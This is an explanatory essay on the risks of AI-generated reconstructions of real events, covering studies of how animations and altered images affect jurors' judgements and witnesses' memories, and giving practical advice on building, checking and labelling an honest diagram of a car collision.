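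The strongest reason to use synthetic material in a film about real events is to hide the identity of someone who needs protection. David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution in the Russian republic of Chechnya. The film-makers laid volunteers' faces over those of the people they filmed. According to KQED's *How AI Could Ruin Documentary Film by Polluting the Truth*, the Archival Producers Alliance considers this use beneficial. The film told viewers at the start that faces had been replaced, and the false faces had slightly soft edges. When one of the men, Maxim Lapunov, decided to speak publicly, his digital face dissolved on screen and his real one appeared.

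France's film and Amnesty's picture had the same purpose, and both replaced faces that could have put people in danger. But France changed only the faces. He used real footage of the tears, the flight from the safe house and the words, and each person behind a false face had agreed to it. Amnesty used software to generate the woman, her arrest and the officers holding her. AP would probably reject both, since it prefers silhouettes and rarely allows even blurring. That rule works for a short interview, but in a feature-length film, an audience that never saw a face would miss much of what the people were going through.

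## What reconstructions do to jurors, witnesses and other viewers

Courts and newsrooms restrict reconstructions because they expect them to change what people believe. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by showing computer animations to mock jurors, volunteers who judge an invented or adapted case. Some animations changed verdicts greatly, and others made no measurable difference. Other experiments tested effects on memory, and their results matter most to people who ask an AI system for a picture of something they experienced.

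### When an animation helps and when it misleads

In 1997 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn asked mock jurors to decide whether a man who had fallen to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. According to The Psychologist, in some versions of the case the body lay 5 to 10 feet from the edge, which suggests a slip, and in others it lay 20 to 25 feet away, which suggests a jump. Some jurors heard only testimony about the distance, and others saw an animation of the fall.

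Jurors who saw a neutral animation more often reached conclusions that fitted the position of the body. When an animation showed one side's version and conflicted with the body's distance from the wall, more jurors reached a conclusion that the physical evidence contradicted. In *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, Norris (2014) links this to jurors' poor understanding of how falling objects behave. Someone who can't work out how far from a wall a person would land after slipping has little reason to doubt an animation that shows the wrong distance.

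Rempel and Burke (2023), in *Technology on trial*, had 238 undergraduates read the transcript of a fictitious murder trial and hear the defendant's testimony, either alone, with a still visual aid or with an animation. The defendant's account fitted the other evidence in some versions but not in others. Across both versions, the odds of an acquittal were about five times as high with the animation as with the still aid or no aid, and the animation helped the defendant even when his account did not fit the evidence. For example, if 20% of jurors would acquit without an animation, an increase of that size would mean that about 56% acquit with one.

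Small choices in an animation can also affect people's judgements. Norris lists experiments in which colour, camera angle or scene order did so. In *Computer-generated images influence trial results*, he explains that people may blame a different driver for the same crash if they see it from another angle. In *Serge*, the experts could rotate the view in front of the jury. When the driver asks for a picture of the van hitting her car, the image generator shows the crash from only one angle, and she may not realise that others were possible.

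### When an animation makes no difference

In *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999) ran a more elaborate experiment and found no effect. They adapted a real Indiana case in which a sixteen-year-old pulled out onto a main road and a food company's delivery truck hit her car, leaving her with severe brain injuries. Her lawyer interviewed the jurors after the trial and was convinced that computer simulations had been decisive.

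The researchers filmed actors performing the trial in two four-hour versions. In one, the girl's expert showed seven simulations lasting about two minutes in total. The simulations showed the truck hitting her at 50 miles an hour but missing her by about 62 feet at 40, the speed on a warning sign. In the other, the expert gave the same conclusions with charts and an aerial photograph. Each of 525 students watched one version, then deliberated in a jury of six or seven for up to two hours.

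| Average result | 45 juries that saw the simulations | 38 juries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of the food company | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Fault of the state, for the dangerous junction | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| Fault of the girl | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Total damages | $3.64 million | $3.32 million |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the company's share of the fault was slightly lower with the simulations, although they were meant to show that its driver could have avoided the crash. Later testimony might have weakened an initial effect, so the researchers tried again with 104 students who decided individually, immediately after the expert had spoken. Those who saw the simulations gave the company 43.2% of the fault and the others gave it 39.1%, again not a significant difference. Students rated the simulations as high-quality evidence, so poor graphics probably don't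 explain the lack of a significant effect.

A result like this doesn't prove that the simulations had no effect. The second study's figures are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall in the company's share to a 14-point rise. The first study is more informative, since its figures make a rise of more than about 4 points unlikely.

Bennett and colleagues think jurors build a story from the evidence and stop needing help once they have one. Most of the students could drive and already knew what a truck coming over a hill at a junction looks like. After the expert had explained the point in words, they learned little more from the simulation.

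A later experiment supports this. In *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)* (2006), Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson compared animations with diagrams in a case about a plane crash and another about a car accident. The animations influenced verdicts about the plane crash but not about the car accident. Few people know how a failing aircraft moves, while most can imagine a car accident without help. However, Norris notes that Dunn and her colleagues, reviewing the research, thought very little was known about why and when animations cause problems.

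If pictures sway people less when the event is familiar, a picture of a van hitting a parked car may not influence a small-claims judge very much. The pictures in *Exhibit A-i* could have a much greater effect, because hardly any viewers have been inside a detention centre on Nauru and could notice a mistake.

### Hindsight

Jurors in a negligence case often have to decide what a driver should have foreseen, although they already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) tested whether animation makes this bias worse.

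The University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes a study of 117 undergraduates that used two animations from real court cases. In a 19-second animation, a car tried to overtake an 18-wheeler and collided with an oncoming truck. In an 11-second one, a truck swerved around a slow vehicle and hit a bus. Some participants watched the collision, others saw a version that stopped before it, and a comparison group read text with diagrams. Everyone then estimated how likely different outcomes were, and those who knew about the collision had to answer as if they did not.

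Hindsight bias appeared in both formats but was more than twice as large with the animations. In a finding new to the researchers, people who watched an animation that stopped just before the collision were more confident that an accident was coming than people who had watched it happen. In *The Visualization Trap*, Roese and Vohs (2010) compare this to the feeling of "just knowing" that a well-hit baseball is going out of the park. Viewers seem to mistake their sense of where a moving object is heading for a judgement about what will happen.

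This second effect disappeared when participants looked through still photos of the same traffic situations at their own pace. An AI-made video may therefore make a collision look more inevitable than a few still pictures would. Still pictures could nonetheless produce ordinary hindsight bias, which also appeared with text and diagrams.

The university quotes Roese as saying that animation makes people "more punitive". That goes further than the task it describes, in which students estimated likelihoods and did not decide on penalties. The finding matters most when a case depends on what someone should have foreseen. Both films also showed the road from above, so viewers had far more information than the people driving. The driver's car was parked, and nobody disputes that she couldn't have avoided the van. But if the van's owner said that a child had run into the road, a smooth video of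 the van approaching the parked car could make his explanation sound worse than it was.

Roese and Vohs also warn that an animation can hide guesswork and, by showing one possibility, make others seem less likely. The Oklahoma court in *Dunkle* had a similar concern about an animation that showed a disputed distance between a gun and a man's chest as a fixed 12 inches.

### Pictures that contain no evidence

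A picture can make a claim more believable without being evidence for it. In experiments that Newman and colleagues published in 2012, people saw celebrities' names and judged claims that each was alive or dead. A photograph of the celebrity made people more likely to accept either claim, although it could not show whether the person had since died. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) suggests that photos make a claim easier to imagine, and that people tend to take this ease as a sign of truth.

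This could happen to the driver's friends even if they know AI made her picture. Once they have seen a white van against a crumpled door, her story is easy to imagine and may feel more certain than when she only told them about it.

Two studies suggest that knowing a picture's legal status doesn't remove its effect. In *Picturing Pain and Suffering* (Park and Feigenson, 2021), mock jurors read testimony from a man with damaged eyesight and from his expert. Some also saw photographs simulating his vision. The researchers told some of these jurors to treat the photographs as substantive evidence and others to treat them as illustrative aids. Jurors who saw the photographs awarded him significantly more for pain and suffering, and JD Supra's *Visualize Damages* reports that this distinction made no significant difference to the awards. *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors'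 Legal Judgments* (Park and Lee, 2020) likewise found that jurors held a defendant more liable when they saw visual evidence, although they could tell substantive evidence from illustrative aids.

Judge Lang similarly knew that AI had made the video of Christopher Pelkey and still spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness. But a higher award isn't necessarily a mistake. People with good eyesight may underestimate how hard it is to live with damaged vision when they only hear it described, and the photographs may have corrected this. Unlike the case of the falling man, the eyesight case had no physical evidence that could show which jurors were closer to the truth.

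### Better recall

There is also evidence that animations help people follow and remember testimony. Norris describes an experiment by Linda Morell in which people who saw an animation along with expert testimony remembered more two weeks later than people who saw still illustrations. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, an earlier study suggested that demonstrative evidence can highlight important information and break the monotony of a long trial.

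Lawyers sometimes quote much more dramatic figures. Bennett and colleagues cite one set from other legal articles, in which people remember, after three days, 10% of what they were told, 20% of what they were shown and 65% of what they were both told and shown. Their own results give little reason to expect that such a large advantage would decide a case.

Better recall is valuable if the picture is accurate, but jurors will also remember any mistakes in it better. In a long trial, they might still recall an invented detail after forgetting the witness who admitted it was a guess.

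### From mock trials to a claims desk

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their decisions. Norris adds that experiments usually vary one or two things, whereas a real trial includes many witnesses, cross-examination and instructions from a judge. In one Florida case that Bennett and colleagues mention, an animation took up about six minutes of an eleven-day trial. The largest effects came from studies in which people judged short written or recorded cases, so those results may overstate what the same animation would do in a real courtroom.

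Unlike a juror, an insurance adjuster may see only one claim form and a few pictures, with no opposing witness and no jury deliberation, and may have only minutes to decide. In these respects, the short experiments resemble an adjuster's job more than they resemble a real trial. But adjusters, unlike the participants in those experiments, handle claims every day and have a financial reason to be suspicious.

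The juror experiments described here all predate current image generators. Most of the animations used simple figures and vehicles, which viewers could hardly have mistaken for film. A photorealistic picture might persuade more people because it looks like a record, or fewer because people have now seen so many fakes. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger, but they show that a picture can influence people who never mistake it for a photograph.

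### How altered pictures change memory

Witnesses can come to remember a picture as part of the event. Wade, Garry, Read and Lindsay (2002) showed adults photographs from their childhood, including one the researchers had altered to show them in a hot-air balloon. None of them had ever taken a balloon ride, but after several interviews, half described at least some images or false memories of one. Garry and Wade later found that a written story about the ride produced false memories more often than the altered photograph did.

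False video can also affect what people are willing to testify. In an experiment that Wade, Green and Nash published in 2010, people (60 of them, according to Live Science's *Fake Videos Alter Perception of Reality*) did a gambling task next to a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. The researchers later falsely claimed that the partner had cheated. Some participants watched a doctored video of the cheating, some only heard that such a video existed, and the rest heard nothing about a video. The researchers then asked everyone to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, and told them it could be used to discipline the partner. Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as those in either other group.

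Hearing about the video had no comparable effect, so seeing it seems to have mattered. According to University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, almost half of those who saw the false footage were prepared to believe it over what they had seen themselves. But a signature doesn't prove that someone had a false memory. Some people may have trusted the video and assumed that they had missed the moment, though the innocent partner would be accused either way.

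In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 Americans 24 images for two minutes, including holiday views, news photographs and a wedding. The participants played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw one of four versions of the set. Two of the versions included 12 images that the researchers had edited with Adobe Photoshop's AI, for example by adding a military vehicle, changing the time of day or altering a bride's expression. In two versions, the researchers had used Luma's Dream Machine, another AI tool, to turn the images into five-second videos. Participants then answered questions about the original images and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

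| What participants saw second | Wrong answers about the 12 images | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original images again | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Videos made from AI-edited images | 38.7% | 5.4 |

The study counts every wrong answer as a false memory, so the first row shows how often people were wrong without AI. Edited images raised that rate by about 12 percentage points, and videos made from them raised it by about 20. Turning the original images into videos did not make a statistically significant difference. Changes to people produced the most wrong answers, but changes to the surroundings, such as the weather or the background, produced the largest proportional increase. The driver might check the van in a picture carefully but miss that the sky is too dark, then later tell a court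 with confidence that it had been getting dark.

Participants knew that the second set had been through a "filter", and every group saw the images labelled as AI-enhanced. People who distrusted the media or knew a lot about AI filters were not significantly less likely to make mistakes. Younger people made slightly more mistakes.

However, these participants were remembering pictures from a few minutes earlier, not a collision or an assault. An event that frightened them or lasted much longer might leave a stronger memory. But a real witness may wait months before testifying and look at a picture many times during the wait, which gives mistakes more opportunity to become fixed in memory.

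An altered picture can influence what people believe even if it isn't convincing. In earlier experiments, Nash gave people surveys about the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or the 2011 royal wedding. Some saw a doctored photograph with protesters and unrest added. In the royal wedding experiments, another group saw a version Nash had deliberately edited badly. The doctored photographs had only small effects on what people believed about the events, but where there was an effect, an obvious fake had about as much influence as a good one. The pictures may have worked by making unrest easier to imagine, much as the celebrity photographs did.

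### The requester's own memory

The driver knows her picture is not a photograph because she asked for it, but she could still lose track of which details came from it. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from "source monitoring", and people often get it wrong. A person may remember a deep crease in a door but not whether they saw it in the street or on a screen.

No experiment described here tested people who commissioned a picture of something that happened to them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect that people who edit their own images may eventually forget what they changed, but left this for future research. The risk to the driver is therefore an inference, though evidence supports most of the steps in it.

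The closest evidence, from Nash, Wade and Lindsay's *Digitally manipulating memory*, concerns people's memories of their own actions. Participants watched and copied simple actions, then saw doctored videos suggesting they had performed others. They also imagined performing some of those other actions, along with some not shown in the videos. In a memory test two weeks later, either the false video or the imagining alone was often enough to distort what people believed and remembered, and their combined effect was at least as large as the sum of the two. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent but Proven Guilty*, also found that a fake video could lead people to believe they had cheated when they had not.

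Someone who asks for a picture of their own experience does both of these things. The driver has to imagine the damage to describe it, and then she sees a detailed version of what she imagined. If the picture looks wrong, she thinks about the scene again, changes the description and gets another. Repeated corrections should make the picture more accurate where she remembers the details, but she also spends a long time looking at details the software invented.

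A witness who remembers a white van will notice if the generator draws a red one. But she doesn't remember how deep the dent was, so a deep dent may look right to her. After enough time, she could sincerely tell a judge that the dent was deep.

Research on police composites, which witnesses also make from memory, suggests that the driver may have less to fear than the doctored-video experiments imply. Wells, Charman and Olson reported in 2005 that building a composite of a suspect's face could make witnesses worse at identifying the person in a later line-up. But when Tredoux and colleagues combined the available studies in 2021, they found no harmful effect overall. The comparison is limited, because a witness chooses or approves each feature of a composite, whereas an image generator supplies a complete scene at once, including parts the witness never thought about.

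Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that gentler versions of a distressing scene might help some people cope with traumatic memories. A person who wants a picture for that reason can reasonably accept some change to what they remember if they will never need to give evidence. The change matters much more for someone who has reported an assault and expects a trial, because they may have to testify from memory.

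### If the requester will testify

A changed memory is especially dangerous in a witness because the witness can also become more confident, and so more persuasive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recount the case of Steve Titus, whom an American jury wrongly convicted of rape. The victim was not very confident when she first picked him out of a set of photographs, but by the trial, after suggestive police procedures and further information from officers, she was much surer. New evidence later pointed to another man, and she realised she had been wrong. Titus died at 35, shortly before a court was due to hear his lawsuit against the police. The case involved no generated pictures, but it shows how an honest witness can become more certain without learning anything more about the crime.

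A person who may have to testify should write down or record their own account before asking for any picture. The account should include what they don't know, such as "I didn't see how deep the dent was", because a picture can later fill that gap in their memory. They should date the account and not change it afterwards.

An early account won't necessarily protect the witness's memory. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found in 2009 that recalling an event before hearing misleading information about it could make people more likely to repeat the misinformation. The account is useful mainly because other people can compare it with what the witness says later. If the driver describes the depth of the dent in her testimony a year later but didn't in her note, her lawyer can ask where that detail came from before the other side does.

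It is safer to wait until after the testimony to make a realistic picture or video. If the driver has already made one, she should stop looking at it, keep the prompts and every version, and tell her lawyer. The other side may ask whether she has seen any pictures of the collision, and a truthful answer will be less damaging if she can show exactly what the software added.

She should also avoid showing the picture to other witnesses. The neighbour who saw the van might be the only independent support for her account. If the neighbour sees the picture first and then describes the same long scrape along the door, nobody will be able to tell whether the neighbour saw the scrape on the van or only in the picture. The police in Goodyear, Arizona, created a similar problem if their witnesses saw the lifelike faces that ChatGPT made from the sketches, because a witness who later recognises a suspect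 might be recognising the generated face.

An AI system can ask whether the user expects to give evidence and, if so, suggest that they write down their account before they see the picture, since the advice isn't useful afterwards.

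## Deciding how realistic and how detailed the picture should be

The account the driver writes before seeing any picture is also the best starting point for the picture, because it records what she knows and what she doesn't. An AI system that has agreed to help her still has to decide what to draw, how realistic to make it, and how to handle the details she can't supply.

### Listing the details

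The system should start by listing what the picture must show to serve its purpose. The judge at her small-claims hearing needs to understand where the car was, which way the van came from and where it hit. The weather, the houses and the van driver's expression don't help with that.

The driver and the system can then mark each detail as documented, remembered or unknown. A documented detail has support that someone else could check, such as an invoice, a map or a measurement. A remembered detail depends on a witness's account, and an unknown detail has neither. If a document contradicts the driver's memory, the list should keep both versions, because the judge may want to ask about the conflict.

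Archaeologists have a similar problem when they make a computer model of a temple and only its foundations survive. The London Charter, whose current version dates from February 2009, sets out principles for this work without prescribing methods. According to the London Charter's *The Principles*, makers should normally use computer visualisation only when it is the most appropriate method. They should also evaluate their sources in a structured way and document enough of the process for others to judge the result. Under the charter, they should tell viewers whether a picture shows a site as it is now, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothesis.

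The driver's list can serve as this kind of record. The principle of using the most appropriate method would also rule out a close-up of the dent, since the repair invoice is better evidence of it.

### Drawing what nobody knows

Leaving out an unknown detail is usually the simplest and most honest choice, but viewers may assume that whatever isn't shown wasn't there. If a picture shows a van on a street with only one parked car, for example, it will look as if the van had plenty of room. If the driver doesn't remember whether other cars were there, the picture should include a note explaining this.

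A neutral stand-in is a plain shape that replaces something real, like the stock figures in the *Serge* animation. It lets viewers follow the action, but its size and position can still imply details. For example, a very long rectangle would suggest a large delivery van, which the driver may not remember.

Showing alternatives side by side is useful when witnesses disagree or several versions are plausible. But it takes more space, and viewers may assume that these are the only possibilities or that all of them are equally likely. Drawing the alternatives on one plan is safer than generating a separate picture for each, because separate pictures may differ in other ways too.

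The fourth option is to mark the uncertainty on the image with a dashed line, a shaded area or a range beside a measurement. This keeps the most information, but viewers have to understand the marks, and too many make a picture hard to read. The marks suit a plan, where a dashed line looks approximate, but they work badly in a photorealistic image, where a dashed edge on a dent looks strange.

Suppose that the invoice records a dent in the rear left door, 55 cm above the ground, and that the driver has since measured the street. Her list might look like this:

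| Detail | Status | In the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the street | Documented by measurement | Two kerbs, marked "8 m" |
| Where the car stood | Remembered, to within about 2 m | Grey rectangle with a bracket showing the range |
| Door that the van hit | Documented by the invoice, and remembered | Point where the two vehicles touch |
| Height of the dent | Documented by the invoice | Bar on a small side view, marked "55 cm" |
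| Depth of the dent | Unknown | Left out |
| Direction the van came from | Remembered | Arrows from the left |
| Van's path just before impact | Unknown | Two dashed lines |
| Van's colour | Remembered | The words "white van" |
| Van's make and size | Unknown | Plain rectangle |
| Van's speed | Unknown | Left out |
| Van's driver | Unknown | Left out |

The van's colour needs to be written down because a white rectangle on white paper could be one that nobody coloured in. The dent's height needs a separate side view because a plan from above can't show it. The height is worth including because anyone who finds the van can compare it with the height of the bumper.

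### Diagram, drawing or photorealistic image

As Cohen and Meskin argue, how much viewers trust a picture depends partly on what type of picture they think it is. Viewers will probably take a schematic diagram as somebody's explanation of where things were. Its main risk is false precision, because neat lines can look like a surveyor's work, so the driver's plan needs the bracket around the car.

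People are likely to take a shaded perspective drawing of the scene as a witness's impression. It can show things a plan can't, such as how a parked lorry blocked the view of a junction. But it needs many more details, and viewers may assume the witness described all of them.

Viewers will tend to take a photorealistic image for a recording or something close to one, and such an image also needs the most invented detail. This ranking of the three styles is a judgement, because the juror experiments did not compare them all for the same event.

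Accident investigators have long dealt with these problems. *Evaluating Computer Graphics Animations* (2021), a paper on air accident animations, warns that they can mislead by emphasising one part of the data, filling gaps with wrong values, relying on wrong assumptions, or showing misleading weather, visibility or light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to avoid this by limiting what it draws. *Creating 3D Animations to Reconstruct Transportation Accidents Illustrating Aviation Accidents* (Spangler, 2004) describes the board's emphasis on "measured, recorded, and calculated data". The board's animation of the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York, did not depict the weather or visibility at the time, and the accompanying notes told viewers so. Without that warning, people might have thought that the pilots could see as clearly as the animation showed.

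Sometimes investigators need to show how a scene looked. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, one question was how well the crews could have seen each other. WEIS Radio's *Aircraft had difficulty seeing each other before deadly mid-air crash near DC* describes two NTSB animations, one from the viewpoint of the airliner's pilots. In the other, a magenta circle follows the airliner's lights for about a minute, until the plane becomes recognisable. The circle helps viewers find the plane and is obviously an addition. The screen goes black at the collision, because showing the impact wouldn't help to answer how well the crews could have seen each other.

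An animation can be useful without looking real. Flight Safety Foundation's *Animating the Data* recounts how the US Justice Department recreated the last moments of Delta Air Lines Flight 191, which crashed in 1985, from 40 kinds of flight-recorder data and other records. The animation looks crude today, but it was effective. The driver has no comparable data, so a realistic video of her collision would look as polished as an NTSB animation without being based on measurements like those.

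### Faces, injuries, words and viewpoint

A system should make several choices separately when someone requests a realistic scene with people in it. If nobody can describe a person's face, the system should leave it out and can use a plain outline to show where the person stood.

Even when the user starts with a photograph of the real person, editing it can reduce the likeness. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that, for most models, a score for facial similarity to the original fell by 22% to 32% over four successive edits. Someone who keeps correcting a portrait should go back to the original photograph each time rather than edit the latest version.

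A realistic picture of an injury shows a size, colour and depth that suggest how hard the blow was. Doctors often mark injuries on a plain outline of a body, and a user could do the same with a note such as "bruise, left forearm, about 5 cm". This shows where the injury was without inventing its appearance. A medical photograph is better evidence if one exists.

Showing spoken words as text is usually safer, because nobody has to invent a tone of voice and the text can note who heard the words and how sure that person is. US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit voice recordings, but the agency can release relevant parts of the transcript, so its animations can show pilots' words as text without imitating their voices.

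The best viewpoint depends on the question. A plan from above suits the driver's hearing because it shows both vehicles and the whole width of the road. A picture meant to show whether the van driver could have seen the parked car should instead use the height and position of the van driver's eyes, if known, because nobody in the street saw the scene from above. A change of angle can lead people to blame a different driver, so the caption should identify whose view it is.

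### Slow motion

Viewers can see an action as more intentional in slow motion than at regular speed, partly because they feel that the person had more time to act. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports this effect from four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in professional football.

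Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 100, viewers rated the time the gunman had to assess the situation at 55 when they watched at regular speed and 69 in slow motion. The researchers also simulated 1,000 juries. At regular speed, 39 of them unanimously found an intent to kill, compared with 150 in slow motion.

That fourfold increase could come from a fairly small change in individual opinions. If each jury had 12 randomly chosen members, 39 unanimous juries would correspond to about 76.3% of viewers seeing an intent to kill, because 0.763 to the 12th power is about 0.039. For 150 juries, the share would be about 85.4%. This calculation ignores the discussions that real jurors have about a case.

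Telling people the true duration did not remove the slow-motion bias, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. Showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it in four more experiments with 2,737 people, quoted by Bownds (2016) in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. The University of Lincoln blog post *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)* adds that viewers get used to a clip's speed, and recommends keeping slow-motion viewing short and avoiding repeats.

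Later studies of sports officials have had mixed results. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees tended to choose harsher penalties after watching slow-motion clips. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* found no significant difference in how elite officials rated intent in slow motion and at normal speed. Long training may protect those officials from the effect of slow motion, but a small-claims judge or a group of neighbours probably won't have had such training.

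Plain figures may have the same problem. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* cites an earlier finding that people see less intention in simple animations when the figures appear to move faster.

All the footage in the murder and sports studies had a true speed that viewers could return to, but a generated video of the van would not. The driver doesn't know how fast the van was going, so the software would have to set a speed. It might stretch a one-second collision to fill a five-second clip, which could make a careless scrape look deliberate. Arrows on a still plan can show how the van moved without implying a speed.

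### How well image models follow instructions

A careful list is useful only if the image model follows it. Models often draw things that a prompt mentions only to exclude or hide them. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 698 such prompts in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. One prompt describes a man holding a whiteboard against his chest, with "Good luck!" written on the hidden side. Depending on the system, 41% to 73% of images showed the excluded or hidden item in a way the prompt didn't call for.

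The researchers selected many of the prompts after a model had failed on them, so those rates don't reflect everyday use. But the systems still got 80% of the images wrong on prompts about hidden things that came from collections of real users' requests.

The commercial systems handled simple exclusions much better. With prompts such as "no horse anywhere in the scene", they drew the excluded thing in at most 12% of images. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) used more varied wording, including "unlit" and "not on the table". By its automatic scoring, what the prompt ruled out remained wholly or partly visible in about 36% of cases for GPT-Image-1.5 and 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Newer versions of both are available and may do better.

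Naming the right colour is also safer than excluding a wrong one. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, none of them a leading commercial system. They produced a correct image 85.0% of the time when asked for a particular colour, but only 31.3% of the time when the prompt forbade one, as in "a non-red cup". Every extra requirement made failure more likely. The best model satisfied a single positive requirement in 76.3% of images, but no model exceeded 8.4% when a prompt combined two requirements with two exclusions.

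Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring attention in three open models. Attention is roughly the weight a model gives each word as it forms the picture. An object that the prompt only mentioned got 83% to 90% of the attention it got when the prompt asked for it. Words such as "no" and "hidden" got less attention than ordinary words.

Leaving an unwanted object out of the prompt worked better than saying it should not appear. The researchers compared two tools that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. Ideogram's tool often deleted any mention of the object and eliminated 58% of the errors. Qwen's tool tended to state that the object was absent and eliminated only 21%.

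The instruction "no driver visible" is therefore risky. Leaving the van's driver out of the prompt may also fail in a realistic scene, because a moving van normally has someone at the wheel. A plan that shows vehicles as rectangles avoids the problem because it has no windscreen through which a driver could be seen.

Editing a real photograph has similar problems. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings of five leading image editors on 1,315 deliberately difficult edits. By a strict standard, Nano Banana Pro avoided unrequested changes in 42.1% of the edits and GPT Image 1.5 in 9.6%.

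More recent image editors have the same fault. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) had five, including GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, change the jaw and neck or the nose of synthetic faces. The instructions were to avoid other changes, such as skin smoothing, but most of the editors altered other parts of the face too. Ilyosbekov then cut out the edited region and pasted it onto the original picture. On a scale of colour difference, this reduced the typical change in the protected part of the face from 3.14 to 0.04. If the driver wanted to add the van to a present-day photograph of her street, this method would keep the rest of the street accurate, but it wouldn't make the van accurate.

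### The brief and the check

The evidence favours a short brief that mentions only what the model should draw. For the driver's diagram, it could read:

> The picture is a flat plan of a straight street from directly above, in thin black lines on white. The distance between the two parallel kerbs is marked "8 m". A grey rectangle labelled "parked car" sits beside the lower kerb, with its front to the right and a bracket underneath marked "within 2 m". A plain rectangle labelled "white van" touches the upper side of the car near the back. Two dashed arrows labelled "possible paths" run from the left edge to the van. Below the plan is a side outline of a car with a short bar on its rear door, marked "55 cm".

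The brief leaves out the van's driver, its speed and the depth of the dent. It also has far more requirements than the prompts in *NegT2IBench*, so the first result will probably contain mistakes. Diagrams can contain mistakes too, and *ImagenWorld* (2026) gives examples of wrong numbers, misplaced labels, faulty charts and unreadable text.

The driver and the system should first check that every item on the list appears in the picture, and then that every item in the picture appears on the list. The second check is how they will notice invented details.

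Suppose the first version includes everything in the brief but adds a second parked car and a jagged star where the vehicles touch. The extra car would suggest that the van had less room, and the star would suggest a violent impact, so both have to be removed. It is safer to erase them in an ordinary drawing program than to ask the model to remove them, because that request would put them in the prompt and might change something else in the picture.

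The system can do part of this check by examining the picture itself, but it should avoid negatively worded questions. Elfatairy and colleagues had eight AI models judge images, and all eight agreed less with human annotators on questions like "Is the bench non-wooden?" than on questions like "Is the bench wooden?" "How many cars are there?" is therefore a better question than "Is there no second car?"

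A chat system may not need an image generator for a plan this simple, because it can write the drawing as code, for instance in SVG, a text format that lists the position of every line, shape and label. The car and the street can then share one scale, and nothing appears unless the code includes it. The system may still put the car beside the wrong kerb, but the driver can spot that, and correcting it won't change the rest of the plan.

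## Labelling the picture so that the label lasts

The driver's plan is now ready to use. If she posts it online, a stranger may see a copy of a copy on a phone and have nobody to ask about it, so the information that stranger needs has to stay attached to the picture.

A viewer needs to know four things: that somebody made the picture after the event, what they made it with, whose account it follows, and which of its details nobody knows. Labels on social media usually cover at most the first two.

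### Three labels for one plan

The shortest label the driver could use is "Made with AI". It adds little, since nobody would mistake a plan with grey rectangles for a photograph. It could also lead one viewer to think software had calculated the collision from data, and so trust the van's position too much, and another to think AI had made up the whole collision. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a study by Altay and Gilardi, found a similar mistake among news readers, who doubted such headlines even when they were true or a human had written them, because they assumed AI had written them entirely.

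A fuller label could read, "Drawn with AI from the account of the parked car's driver. Not a recording." Viewers would then know that the picture was based on one person's account, but they might still think that the driver saw everything on the plan, including the van's exact path. They might also take "8 m" and "55 cm" for guesses, although she measured the street and the invoice records the height of the dent.

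The most complete label separates these sources:

> This picture was drawn with AI from the account of the parked car's driver. The width of the street, the damaged door and the height of the dent were measured or documented. The driver remembered the position of the car and the colour and direction of the van. The van's size, speed and path are unknown. The white rectangle and dashed lines are stand-ins.

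Even this label can mislead. The invoice is evidence that the car was dented, but not that the van did it, since a garage usually can't tell who hit a car. Viewers may also assume that the van took one of the two dashed paths, when it could have taken another. No label can show whether the driver is telling the truth.

The label is about 50 words, which is also too long for a small copy of the plan. She could put a short version inside the picture, such as "AI drawing of one driver's account. Van's size and path unknown", and the full version in the caption.

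The AI system should draft these labels from the list it made before drawing, because people aren't good at describing what AI did to a picture. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested an experimental social media feed that lets people outline the generated regions of pictures they post and explain why they used AI. Fifteen creators each posted three pictures about a conflict between the United States and Iran, after reading notes on how each one was made. One picture, of an airstrike, was entirely generated. Six creators outlined nearly all of it, three outlined part of it and six outlined nothing. One creator chose "audio cleanup" as the technique for all three pictures, though none had sound.

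### Text in the picture and text beside it

Words inside the picture are the simplest label and one of the most durable. Screenshots and re-uploads copy them, though heavy compression can make small letters unreadable. Cropping is a bigger problem because people tend to put labels in a corner. The driver could print hers between the two kerbs, so that cropping it out would also remove part of the street.

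Anyone who wants to remove visible text can do so. On a plan with a white background, they could paint over the words in seconds.

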